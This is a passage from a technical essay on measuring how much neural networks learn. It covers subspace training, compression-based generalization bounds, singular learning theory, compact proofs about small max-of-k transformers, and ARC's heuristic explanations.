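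A network that has learned very little can also have a short code. Hinton and van Camp trained a network with 521 adjustable numbers to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 examples. With a penalty on the information in the weights, its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 without the penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay instead. But the solution with the shortest total description made nearly all the weights equal and did no better than guessing the average, which Hinton and van Camp call "a serious embarrassment". They avoided it by phasing in the penalty gradually. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports a similar problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the models with the best codes of this type were less accurate than normally trained ones.

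### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, shortened the description by restricting where training can go. They wrote a network's D weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. Each entry of z moves all the weights at once in a fixed random pattern, so the network can reach only a d-dimensional slice of the space of possible weights.

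A small slice can be enough because many settings of the weights solve the same task. In an example from the paper, 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions. A random slice of ten dimensions almost surely meets this set, while a smaller one almost surely misses it, just as a random line in ordinary space meets a plane but misses another line. The intrinsic dimension of this problem is therefore 10, the number of conditions.

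For real networks, Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one. A 199,210-weight network with two hidden layers of 200 units each needed about 750 dimensions on MNIST. LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights, needed 290. Storing the first network requires only a seed for θ₀, a seed for P and 750 numbers, which reduces its size from 793 kilobytes to 3.2.

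The size of the update a network needed depended much more on the task than on the number of weights. Among 20 networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. CIFAR-10 needed 2,900 dimensions with LeNet and 9,000 with a fully connected network. On ImageNet, a network with 1.25 million weights needed more than 500,000 dimensions.

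A network can meet the 90% threshold and still perform considerably worse than one trained normally. For a digit classifier that normally gets 98% right, the threshold is about 88%, which allows six times as many errors. Li and colleagues also tried to measure the dimension at which performance matches normal training, but the result varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights.

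Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, show that some tolerance is unavoidable. They define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set of solutions with probability one. If the set is flat, d is the number of independent conditions a solution must satisfy. But if all the solutions lie within some finite distance of the origin, any slice with fewer dimensions than there are weights has some chance of missing them, so the intrinsic dimension equals the full number of weights. They suggest either allowing a small probability of missing the solutions or accepting near-solutions, and the intrinsic dimension then depends on the tolerance chosen.

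### Fine-tuned language models

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned pretrained language models in random subspaces to recognize paraphrases. A refined version of their method also learns how strongly to change each layer. With it, RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, reached 90% of its normal fine-tuned performance by training 207 numbers on a task with about 3,700 examples and 774 numbers on a task with 363,000 pairs of questions.

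The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 numbers on the same tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the dimension needed for later tasks kept falling as pre-training continued.

These figures exclude everything the models learned from their original training text. The 207 numbers for recognizing paraphrases modify a model that already represents language, while the 750 numbers for MNIST modify random weights, so the counts don't show that recognizing paraphrases takes less learned structure than recognizing digits. The threshold is also lenient for a yes-or-no question. If normal fine-tuning gives 90% accuracy, 81% is enough, and coin flips would give 50%.

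### A seed, a short update and a guarantee

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) encoded the result of subspace training in bits. They trained the numbers in z and rounded each to one of a few shared values, which they adjusted during further training. They then encoded the rounded numbers, using fewer bits for the more common values. Neither seed adds any bits, because the sender and receiver agree on both in advance.

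For MNIST, the best result used 1,000 numbers, each set to one of seven shared values. Choosing among seven values takes at most 2.81 bits, so the 1,000 choices take about 2,810 bits. The list of shared values and their frequencies takes another 182 bits. The total is about 0.37 kilobytes, close to the 0.38 that Lotfi and colleagues report.

A short code gives a guarantee about new data, because few networks have short codes and it is unlikely that one of them fits a large training set by luck. A standard version of the bound, for a network with a code of K bits and n training examples, is

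$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}},$$

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter formula of the same kind, with δ = 0.05.

| Dataset and starting weights | Numbers trained | Compressed size | Bound on error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 90% |
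| FashionMNIST (clothing), random | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ImageNet | 3,000 | 1.0 KB | 35.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), random | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99% |

The CIFAR-10 network with random starting weights has somewhat more weights than its 50,000 training images, so storing the weights at 32 bits each would take about 200 kilobytes or more. For ImageNet, the compressed size was 46.3 kilobytes and the upper bound on the error rate was 93.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% from guessing.

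The compressed networks lose a lot of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, 1.2 kilobytes is about 9,800 bits, for which the formula above gives a gap of 26 percentage points between the training error and the bound. Since the bound is 58.2%, the network apparently misclassified about 32% of its training images, whereas ordinary training fits nearly all of them. A shorter code lowers the bound, as does a better fit, so the network with the lowest bound isn't the most accurate one.

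The compressed size counts only what training adds to the starting weights, so it depends on which starting weights are chosen. Lotfi and colleagues also trained a network normally on 80% of the CIFAR-10 images and used the result as the starting weights. The best bound, 16.6%, then came from leaving those weights unchanged (an update of zero dimensions), so the compressed size included none of the learning. They therefore argue that such bounds explain little about why networks generalize, even though the bounds give much stronger guarantees.

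### Later bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to nearly a billion weights. They combined random subspaces with low-rank updates, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. The compression was so severe that the resulting models wrote poor text.

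*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) derived bounds that benefit from the number of tokens in the training data instead of the much smaller number of documents. The models therefore needed far less compression, and the paper obtained meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. But for the largest models it rounded the finished weights, so the code describes the whole matrix, including any leftover initialization. This makes these later results worse evidence about how much training adds to a random start, though they are better evidence about models in actual use.

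### Networks trained to be compressible

Subspace training gives the update a short description by construction. The results show that such an update can be enough for a certain level of performance, but not that ordinary training produces one. An ordinary update moves through all the dimensions and can contain training noise and arbitrary choices, and a direct code would have to describe all of it.

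Compressing a network after ordinary training gives much longer codes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) did this by removing weights and rounding the rest. Its best ImageNet network took 358 kilobytes, nearly eight times the later figure, and gave a slightly worse bound of 96.5%. Lotfi and colleagues tried the same approach on CIFAR-10 and could remove only about half the weights before accuracy dropped significantly. The compressed network took 57.8 kilobytes instead of 1.2. These figures are also only upper limits, because better codes for ordinary networks may exist.

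Subspace training also preserves nearly all of the initialization. In the MNIST network of Li and colleagues, training could alter the weights along only 750 of 199,210 dimensions. A random subspace of that size contains about 0.4% of the squared norm of W0, so the other 99.6% must remain in the finished network. The learned part is hard to detect because each weight's change is a sum of 750 random numbers, each multiplied by an entry of z. A spectral test would probably classify much of this update as noise, although a few kilobytes describe it exactly.

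A seed describes the starting weights in few bits, but replacing them with a fresh random draw would probably not work. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not work for the layers of their digit classifier.

Even subspace training can't keep the update short if the labels are random. Fifty thousand random labels with ten possible values contain about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 kilobytes. A network that reproduces them all from the images must contain roughly that much information, because random labels can't be compressed. For the real CIFAR-10 labels, Lotfi and colleagues' best network and the corrections to its predictions took only 8.6 kilobytes in total.

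### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how precisely one must specify a network's weights without restricting how training finds them. Consider all settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set typically shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Picking out a region of that volume takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so each halving of the tolerated loss costs λ more bits.

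If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If each of D weights affects the loss separately in this way, λ is D/2. The ten conditions on 1,000 numbers give λ = 5, because each condition contributes 1/2 and the other 990 dimensions, which need no precision, contribute nothing.

In these simple cases, λ is half the number of conditions, but it can be smaller. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below ε over a range proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. There is still only one condition, w = 0, but small deviations from it raise the loss much less. Neural networks have many such degenerate directions, which is why the theory applies to them and classical statistics does not.

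With n training examples, it makes sense to specify the weights just precisely enough that the excess loss is about 1/n, because the data can't reliably distinguish smaller differences. This takes about λ log₂ n bits, or about 79 bits for λ = 5 and 60,000 examples. To estimate λ for a large network, researchers sample many settings near the trained weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate applies only near those weights and depends on how well the sampling works.

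In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used the theory to extend the minimum description length principle to models with degenerate directions. They compressed Pythia language models using methods that included rounding weights and factorizing matrices, and found that estimates of λ correlated closely with how compressible the models were. This supports reading λ as a measure of description length in practice, but a correlation across models doesn't give the number of bits in any one of them.

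The learning coefficient also doesn't distinguish learned weights from weights left over from initialization. If later layers rely on a random starting value, that value needs as much precision as a learned one, and any learned value that no longer affects the loss needs none.

### Why the numbers are not comparable

| Measure | What it counts | Starting point | Performance required |
|---|---|---|---|
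| Bits-back cost | Bits to state each weight as precisely as needed | Centre of the prior | Set by a trade-off with the cost of errors |
| Intrinsic dimension | Adjustable numbers in a random subspace | Random or pre-trained weights | Usually 90% of normal |
| Compressed size in Lotfi and colleagues | Bits for a rounded update | Random or pre-trained weights | Whatever gives the best bound |
| Learning coefficient | Extra bits for each halving of the tolerated loss | None | Loss close to that of the trained network |

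Converting a dimension into bits requires choosing how precisely to store each number. The 750 numbers for MNIST take 24,000 bits at 32 bits each, but would take about 2,100 at the 2.81 bits each that Lotfi and colleagues needed for their own numbers.

To memorize 50,000 random MNIST labels with 90% accuracy, a network trained in a random subspace needed 190,000 dimensions. At 32 bits each, these take about 6 million bits, at least 36 times as many as the labels contain. A random subspace stores arbitrary facts inefficiently, so its dimension gives only an upper limit on what the network has learned.

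The epiplexity estimates of Finzi and colleagues describe a dataset, so they aren't comparable with these numbers either. A normally trained network may learn far more of a dataset's structure than a network confined to a thousand dimensions, even if both start from the same seed.

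## Why unexplained noise defeats short proofs

A seed and a few thousand bits can specify a network completely, but this short description doesn't make it easy to prove anything about the network's behavior. A proof's length depends on how much computation is needed to check it, and someone who rebuilds the weights from a seed must still run the network on every input. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said he wants to compress the record of running a network on all its data, not the network itself.

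Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. It did, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much less than the network achieved. The main obstacle was the residue, the part of the weights their explanation did not account for.

### Networks that find the largest number

The experiments used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different seed to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, an internal width of 32, and no feedforward layers. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

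The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the list. It then copies information mostly from the numbers with the highest scores. Apart from a small contribution from each number's position in the list, the possible scores form a 64-by-64 table. This table is nearly rank one, since its largest singular value is about 7,800, roughly 620 times the next largest.

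The single large component is almost the same in every row, so the last number hardly affects the scores. It rises steadily from column to column, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. By the usual standards of interpretability, an explanation of the network can therefore omit that part. A proof must still account for any part the explanation omits, because that part is still in the network and could in principle change its answers.

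### Proofs that assume the worst

Each proof has two parts: a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program.

To save operations, the program replaces some parts of the network with a simplified description. It must then allow for anything the real parts might do, so it uses the values that would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". Ordinary ablation instead replaces a part with zeros or typical values and measures the effect.

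Running the network on some of the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves a lower bound on its accuracy, without any understanding of how it works. Running it on half of them proves an accuracy of about 50%. The brute-force proof runs it on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of two wrong numbers can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. For example, if the network answers 50 for both 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, then it also answers 50 for 50, 12, 30, 7. The full argument also covers different orders and repeated numbers. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times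 fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

The cubic proof saves more computation as the list gets longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in less than two minutes and proves that the network is at least 88.4% accurate. Gross told Filan that moving from brute force to the cubic proof requires only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number.

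Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers sufficiently far below the largest as one group, and assume that the head copies from whichever of them would most harm the output. They count a list as a failure if its second-largest number is too close to the largest, which is the case for about 6.9% of lists in the main network. They also bound several parts of the network separately and add the bounds.

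Bounding parts separately can give a much looser bound than bounding their sum. Suppose two contributions to an output score are +5 and −5 for one value of the last number, and −5 and +5 for another. Their sum is always zero, but a proof that finds the minimum of each contribution separately can only guarantee that the sum is at least −10. If someone notices that the contributions share a part with opposite signs, the proof can combine that part first and show that the sum is zero. Gross and colleagues use a step like this, and without it the average accuracy proved by their best sub-cubic method falls from 70% to 35%.

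They tried 102 strategies in total: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Treatment of the attention scores | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the whole network on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Computes the full table | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Computes the full table | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
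| Low-rank attention | Simple pattern, with an error bound from partly multiplied matrices | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | Simple pattern, with an error bound from each matrix separately | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The quadratic proof saves hardly any operations in such a small network, because checking the copying step accounts for much of the work in every sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues could not shorten that check and think this is partly because they don't fully understand how the network copies. With the quadratic method, the work for the attention part grows only with the number of weights, which would matter a great deal in a large model. However, the method more than halves the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

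### How small errors become a large bound

Suppose a sum contains 1,000 independent errors, each +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. Most of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{1000}\times 0.01 \approx 0.32.$$

If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 10, about 32 times as large. Independent errors would essentially never do this, but the weights of a trained network are fixed numbers, and a proof can't assume they behave as if they were independent.

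Adding up the actual errors takes 1,000 operations for one sum, but the product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices contains a million such sums, and computing them all takes a billion multiplications. A short proof might use each of the two million matrix entries only once, in which case it must bound the sums without computing them.

The overestimate compounds over successive matrix multiplications, because each one starts from the previous one's worst case. If each step overestimates the error by a factor of 32, three steps overestimate it by a factor of about 33,000.

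Something similar happens in the attention head. The table of scores is a product of four matrices. The outer two represent the numbers, and the inner two are the head's query and key matrices. Gross and colleagues first removed the largest singular components from each of the four. They could efficiently compute every term that involves a removed component, which left only the product of the four remainders.

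The question is how much this leftover product can change the difference between two scores in the same row. Before the network rescales its scores, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7. In the main network, the leftover product changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, so it can't make the head prefer a smaller number. Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, however, and cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

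| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the spectral norm of the result | 10.7 |
| Multiply the spectral norms of the four remainders | 43 |
| Go through the remainders one by one, adding up absolute values | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four remainders | 2,732 |

The spectral norm bounds the difference between two entries of a row because that difference equals the row multiplied by a vector with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the spectral norm. The four remainders have spectral norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, so the bound is about 43.

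The figure of 43 assumes that each matrix's direction of greatest stretch lines up with the next one's. This is very unlikely for random matrices. A square random matrix stretches some direction about twice as much as a typical direction, so each such matrix can multiply the overestimate by about 2. The Frobenius norm is easier to compute, but it exceeds the typical stretch by a factor of √n, or 5.7 at width 32.

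An error of 97 equals the score difference between numbers about 14 apart. A proof with this bound can rely on the head only when the largest number exceeds the others by about 15 or more, which is true of about 36% of lists. This is roughly consistent with the 31.6% that the quadratic proof achieves on average. An error of 2,732 corresponds to a gap of almost 400, but the numbers only go up to 63, so a proof with that bound can't guarantee anything about the head's attention.

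When the four matrices are bounded separately, adding up absolute values still proves an accuracy far above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 numbers. Gross and colleagues describe the result of bounding the matrices separately as trivial, which is true of the Frobenius bound but not of this one. The choice of bounding method can therefore greatly change the accuracy proved, even when the explanation of the network is the same.

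How well we understand a network also affects the guarantees we can prove about it. Among the 151 networks, those whose score table was closer to rank one tended to have better guarantees from the same type of proof. For the spectral norm method, the ratio measuring this closeness explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### Why not multiply the matrices?

Multiplying four small matrices is easy, and Gross agreed with Filan that it wouldn't be so bad even in a large model. But most networks have nonlinear functions between their matrices, so the effect of an error depends on which units are active, and multiplying the matrices in advance no longer gives the right answer. Checking every combination of active units could take as much work as running the network on all its inputs.

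Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. This is speculation, but it would explain why more interpretability work might not solve the problem. A researcher can shorten a proof by finding a pattern in the weights, but there may be no pattern if the errors cancel only because thousands of unrelated numbers happen to have different signs.

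Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that could kill the person, and some poisons are deadly in tiny amounts. Interpretability research mostly studies the mechanisms a network has, but a proof must also show that none of the possible harmful mechanisms are present.

### Replacing the residue with random numbers

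If the residue has no structure, random numbers of the same size should behave the same way. Gross and colleagues tested this in the main network by replacing the entries of the four remainders with random ones and multiplying the matrices again. They did this 100 times, using either shuffled values from the original matrices or new draws from a bell curve. The largest difference between two scores within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

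The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the shuffled average, so the remainders aren't completely random, even though the entries of each closely follow a bell curve. Shuffling reveals this because it changes only the arrangement of the entries, not their sizes. The errors are larger where both the last number and the number being scored are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so small errors in the scores do less harm and training would do less to remove them.

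For a short explanation, the deviation from randomness is fairly small. Treating the remainders as random predicts a largest error of 1.31, about 30% below the actual 1.85, while the bound of 97 is about 52 times the actual error. The underestimate wouldn't matter here, because both 1.31 and 1.85 are well below the 7 that separates neighbouring numbers. But the test covers one measurement in one network, and a larger hidden pattern could make the random assumption seriously wrong.

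In 2024 the group also had very preliminary evidence from networks that do modular addition. When they randomized the supposed noise in these networks, the guarantees got worse about as steeply as they do in worst-case proofs. If that holds up, much of the supposed noise was structure that nobody had explained yet, and the pessimism of the proofs was only part of the problem.

### Is the residue leftover initialization?

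Gross and colleagues use "noise" to mean residue, which can have any origin, but their training recipe makes leftover initialization a plausible source. They trained with AdamW for 3,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. This makes λΣη 0.03 in the earlier decay formula, so decay alone would leave each starting weight at 97% of its initial value.

The residue in the query and key matrices is also too large to have come from random batches alone. After removal of the largest component, the query matrix has an average Frobenius norm of 4.43, which gives a typical size of 0.14 across its 1,024 entries. The usual initialization rules give starting weights of about 1/√32, or 0.18, in a layer with 32 inputs. If Adam's steps had been pure noise, they would have added only about 0.001 × √3000, or 0.055, to a typical weight.

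The spectra of the query and key remainders also look random. In a 32 by 32 matrix of independent random entries, the largest singular value is about 0.35 times the Frobenius norm. The ratio is 0.34 for the query remainder and 0.35 for the key remainder. The remainders of the matrices that represent the numbers fit less well. Their ratio is 0.38 even after removing two components, while random entries in a matrix of that shape would give about 0.30. They probably contain more learned structure than the query and key remainders.

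These calculations are only indirect evidence, because a matrix can look random without coming from the starting weights. A direct comparison would be easy because Gross and colleagues published their code and the seed of the main network. One could regenerate that network's starting weights and measure how strongly they correlate with each remainder.

Whether the noise is left over from initialization or came from training would matter more for understanding the network's history than for the length of the proof. The bounds depend on how large the noise is and how little the proof assumes about its arrangement, so training noise of the same size would cause the same trouble. Knowing the random seed wouldn't help much, because finding out how the starting weights combine would still take just as many multiplications.

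### Other tasks with the same obstacle

Gross told Filan about two follow-up projects, one on modular addition and one on group operations. In the first, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied how the feedforward layer of a modular-addition network multiplies the waves described earlier. They found that the layer's neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up narrow boxes, one from each neuron.

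The curve repeats, so shifting it around the circle doesn't change the integral. A proof therefore mainly has to show that the approximate integral is positive, rather than check each possible answer separately. For this part of the network, the work of checking the proof grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running the network on every input takes work proportional to their product.

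Yet the guarantees are loose. Some boxes are too large and others too small, and in the real network these errors mostly cancel. Gross said the researchers know where the boxes are but not why that arrangement gives such a good approximation, so the proof has to allow for the errors adding up. The errors come from approximating a smooth curve with a limited number of neurons, so they would exist even if training had erased every starting weight, although the starting weights may influence where the boxes end up.

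In the second project, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. They first prove, with a short symmetry argument, that an idealized network gives the right answers. They then bound the difference between the idealized and the real network, largely through tedious matrix calculations. According to Gross, the methods for bounding errors in the largest-number task carried over unchanged to both later projects.

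At the time of the interview, Gross had also begun applying the idea to language models using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations in all layers at once, as a combination of a few active "features" from a large collection. In a proof, one would first calculate the loss that the crosscoder's description predicts, then bound how far the real model could depart from it.

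The simplest way to bound the error is to treat every feature as a possible disturbance to the others. If about 100 features are active at once, each has 99 error terms that could all add up. Checking how pairs of features interact gives better bounds, but the work grows with the square of the number of features. Even so, Gross expected the guarantees to be worthless unless the crosscoder had almost as many features as the dataset had examples. He planned to set aside the worst-case bounds and use the size of the interactions to find where the explanation was incomplete.

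He was similarly pessimistic about existing explanations of large models. A short proof might safely use the fact that a model treats two capitalizations of a word the same way, but he thought almost any more complicated explanation in current use would make the bound useless. This is an expert's estimate, because nobody can run the brute-force comparison on a model that large.

### Removing the noise from the network

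If noise is the obstacle, one solution is to change the network. In the largest-number networks, one could replace the score table with its rank-one part and prove properties of the simplified network. Gross recalled that this replacement slightly improves performance. The proof would apply to the simplified network, which could be used in place of the original.

This works only if the network doesn't need what is removed. It would fail for Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier, which relied on its random starting values, and for the language models whose exam scores collapsed when Dewage and colleagues removed part of the bulk.

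A gentler method is to keep training the network while penalizing whatever the explanation leaves out, so that the network can adapt as the noise shrinks. Gross said he was advising such projects. They might not have to remove all the noise, because the error in the attention scores is a product of four remainders. Halving every entry in all four would divide the bound of 97 by 16, to about 6, which is less than the difference of 7 between neighbouring numbers.

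Stronger weight decay might also help. With a decay of 1, as in the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the same 3,000 steps would shrink the contribution of the starting weights to about 5% of its original size. Decay would not remove noise that training keeps adding, or weights that the network uses for something unexplained.

Some noise can't simply be suppressed, because it comes from parts of the network that do useful work elsewhere. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 concepts as random directions. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the concepts barely interfere. Proving this directly means checking about 50 million pairs of directions. Gross suggests "derandomization", or replacing the random directions with ones chosen by a systematic rule. A short argument about the rule could then bound the interference between all pairs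 at once. It isn't clear how to rearrange a large trained network this way without damaging it.

### Noise injection, quantization and sparsity

Another option is to add fresh random noise to each layer's output, during training and in use. The network must then learn mechanisms strong enough to survive the noise, and a much smaller fixed residue has little effect. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the residue shifts a layer's output by a vector whose length is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The shift then changes the probability of any outcome by at most 4 percentage points. Over ten layers, these changes add up to at most 40 points, whereas worst-case errors can multiply from layer to layer.

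This would be a real improvement, but the added noise may reduce accuracy, and the guarantee applies to a network that behaves partly at random. A proof still needs a worst-case bound on the shift within each layer, and that bound must again allow for the possibility that 1,000 small errors all have the same sign.

Quantization restricts each weight to a small set of values. If zero is one of them and the values are 0.1 apart, a leftover weight of 0.03 becomes exactly zero, and the proof can ignore it. But coarse rounding after training could erase much of the learned pattern and keep the noise, because in the earlier example of width 4,096, the pattern changed a typical weight by only 3% of its starting size. If rounding is part of training, the network can learn a pattern that survives it.

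Quantization alone doesn't remove the gap between typical and worst-case errors. A thousand errors of either +0.01 or −0.01 can still add up to 10 in the worst case.

Sparse training pushes most weights to exactly zero, which reduces the gap between the worst-case and typical total error. With n errors of equal size, the worst case is √n times the typical total, or about 32 times for 1,000 errors. If only 10 errors of 0.01 remain, the typical total is about 0.03 and the worst case is 0.1, so the ratio falls to about three. The proof also has fewer numbers to cover.

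But a sparse network can still consist of leftover initialization. Ramanujan and colleagues found subnetworks that kept 30% of the original network's weights, all at their random starting values. Reducing 1,000 errors to 300 still leaves a worst-case total about 17 times the typical total. To make short proofs possible, sparse training would have to remove far more weights or leave the remaining ones in an arrangement that someone can explain.

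One can also leave the network as it is and accept a weaker guarantee. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product, and Gross thought this was promising. If 1,000 randomly chosen entries out of a million are all small, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the entries, or 3,000, are large. Even one large entry could change the network's answer for some inputs.

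## Whether treating noise as random makes explanations short

A short proof about a network has to allow for the possibility that 1,000 small errors all have the same sign. Researchers at ARC want to use a best guess instead. They treat the errors as unrelated and expect most of them to cancel, unless someone has pointed out a connection between them.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind this. For two quantities X and Y with no known connection, it sets

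$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

until someone finds a reason to think they are related. Errors with an average of zero then have an average product of zero, so when one squares their total, only the squares of the individual errors remain. This is why 1,000 errors of ±0.01 typically add up to only 0.32.

### Guesses that new arguments can overturn

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 this is about 1 in 85, which predicts 1.2 such pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%. The range contains four pairs, and the difference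 could easily be chance.

The same rule also predicts 1.2 pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but there are none, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The estimate was bad because the rule ignored this connection between neighbours, and it has to change once someone notices the connection. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such arguments cover only chance, not the risk of having overlooked something.

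ARC proposes to formalize this reasoning with a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. ARC calls the resulting account of a network's behaviour a heuristic explanation. The estimator always has a best guess and revises it as it receives arguments, unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof.

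Averaging the best proven upper and lower bounds is a poor estimator because its estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so they must add up to 1. Averaging the bounds of 0 and 1 gives an estimate of ½ for each product, for a total of 2. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate for each product is ½ × ½ = ¼, which gives the correct total of 1.

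Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including consistent sums and respect for proofs, and they knew of no estimator with all six. They don't require every valid argument to improve the guess. If two errors are +5 and −5, a guess of zero for their sum is right, and an argument that accounts for only the +5 makes it worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

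### An estimate for the largest-number network

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to a close relative of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied. His network has the same basic design but picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. It has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. He estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, in four steps:

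1. For each possible largest number, multiply the weight matrices to get the exact attention scores, and work out how the scores are distributed over random lists.
2. Turn the scores into attention, treating the scores of the nine smaller numbers as independent of each other.
3. Add up the contributions to each output score as if they were independent.
4. Turn the output scores into probabilities and average over the possible largest numbers.

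The program stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. It runs in about three seconds.

The estimate was 0.99992, and the true value, measured on random inputs, was 0.99990. For the version with four numbers, the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues guaranteed an average of only 95.3%. Because any guess near 100% would be close for an almost perfect network, Gabriel Wu also tested the method on 100 damaged copies, made by adding random noise to every weight. On these, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten numbers per distribution lowered the estimates, so some of the excess probably came from coarse rounding and the rest from connections that the method ignored.

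The program in this explanation multiplies the actual weight matrices, including any leftover noise, instead of replacing the noise with a standard deviation. It assumes independence only between the quantities it computes from those matrices. This avoids the worst-case assumptions of a proof, but the program still uses every weight.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by adding two quantities, both in bits. One is how surprising the explanation itself is, meaning how many arbitrary choices or coincidences it contains. The other is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation.

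*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

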